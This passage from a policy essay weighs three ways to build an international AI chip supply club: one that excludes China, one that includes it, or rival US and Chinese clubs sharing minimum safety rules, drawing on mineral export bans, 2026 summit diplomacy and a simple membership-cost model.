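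In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider American chip controls. It added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and extended them that October. The Straits Times credits the controls with helping to force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, and the two governments agreed on a truce that autumn.

Beijing has suspended the mineral ban until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider truce expires on 10 January. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), and at the end of that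 month Beijing imposed new controls on exports of advanced robots.

A mineral ban can hurt faster than a chip ban, because factories use up their gallium while data centres can keep running the processors they have. Beijing can also divide the club by treating its members differently. BOL News reported that it was unclear whether Japan would get the same relief on rare earths as the United States. But each mineral ban makes it more profitable to open mines and refineries elsewhere, which weakens the threat of further bans. Washington's chip controls have the same drawback.

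China has so far held back on retaliating against American chip regulations. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that President Xi Jinping wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. A formal club to exclude China would give him a much stronger reason to retaliate than another American regulation would.

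### A club without China

The case for leaving China out at first is that the suppliers could start soon and set demanding rules. Russia could sell its diamonds to buyers outside the G7, but China would struggle to buy advanced chips outside the club, because nearly all the sellers would be members. The suppliers' advantage may also be temporary. If Chinese memory production grows in 2027 and 2028, k will rise, and exclusion would then put less pressure on Beijing than it would now.

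That pressure can lead to an agreement only if China is able to join. The model's condition applies to a state that can choose whether to join. If the members would keep China out whatever it did, China could gain nothing by adopting their rules, and the ban would only give the members a lead. The club would have to publish terms that China could meet and then honour them, even if Congress wanted to keep the chips in the United States.

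The main objection is that Beijing would probably respond by building more chip factories. It has already discouraged chip imports when Washington was willing to sell, and a club would strengthen the Chinese officials who favour self-reliance. CFR's figures suggest that those factories would remain far behind Nvidia for several years. But China already has the equivalent of nearly two million H100s, by Juniewicz's estimates, and its developers could use them to build a dangerous model outside the club's rules and inspections.

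Members could use their lead for safety. A developer that is two years ahead can spend six months testing a model and still be ahead. But a trade ban doesn't require the developer to do this, and Kimi K3 suggests that the lead is smaller than that.

### A club with China from the start

A club that included China would bring the world's two leading AI powers under the same rules. The diamond scheme did the same by admitting every large producer. Chinese companies could buy chips openly, which would remove most of the demand for smuggled chips, and China could register the smuggled chips it already has in return for an amnesty. Members would also avoid a mineral embargo and a WTO complaint from China.

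Admitting China would also give it a large amount of compute before anyone knew whether inspections worked. Once it had stocked up, China could refuse inspectors or leave the club. A double majority vote that excluded the accused member would at least stop China from vetoing its own suspension. The club could also release chips in stages as China opened its data centres to inspectors, and keep chip-making machines out of the deal.

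Those safeguards make membership less attractive to Beijing. Tang and Tran point out that tighter customer checks make a government more afraid of espionage and more eager to rely on its own hardware. If China came to depend on the club's chips, it would also lose half its relative position within ten months of a suspension, at the growth rate in the previous section. That loss would make the threat of suspension credible to the other members, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse membership unless the United States accepted the same inspections and the same risk of losing supplies. Washington has shown no sign that it would accept those terms.

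### Rival clubs with a common minimum

The third possibility is that the United States and China each lead their own club, keep their trade restrictions and agree on a few rules that both clubs enforce. They might report serious AI incidents to each other, protect powerful models from theft, test whether those models could help someone make biological weapons, and give notice of the largest training runs. Neither side would have to sell the other chips or give it a vote in its club.

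This is closest to what the two governments are already discussing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The guardrails are only an intention so far, because no public text defines them.

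The obvious weakness is enforcement. Each club could suspend its own members, but neither could punish the other by withholding chips it already refused to sell. If China hid a training run, the United States could stop sharing information or raise tariffs, but both measures would become part of trade disputes over soybeans and gallium.

Rival clubs might also compete for members by relaxing their rules. Suppose Brazil can join club A, with share m₁ of the chip market and compliance cost c₁, or club B, with m₂ and c₂. It earns more in A as long as

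c₁ − c₂ < V(m₁ − m₂).

If A has 90 per cent of the market and B has 10 per cent, A's rules can cost Brazil up to 80 per cent of V more than B's before Brazil prefers B. If China's production grows until the split is 70 to 30, that margin falls to 40 per cent of V. A common minimum standard limits competition between the clubs to offer looser rules, because it raises c₂, the cost of B's rules. The American side therefore benefits most if Beijing agrees to the minimum while Chinese chips are still scarce.

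A safety agreement needs rules that bind both Chinese and American developers, and some way for each government to check the other. Joint membership would do the most to provide both, but neither government seems ready to accept it. A common minimum could begin with rules that are useful even when checks are poor. For instance, an incident report helps the country that receives it even if the sender does not report everything. Limits on training would have to wait until both governments allow the necessary data-centre inspections, which neither does now.

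A club without China would only give its members an advantage, unless they were willing to trade part of it away. They could offer China a fixed number of chips, kept in data centres open to inspectors, in return for a limit on the largest training runs. That offer could work only if the United States stopped selling similar chips without such a condition, and if Beijing wanted the chips more than it wanted the H200s in Hong Kong.
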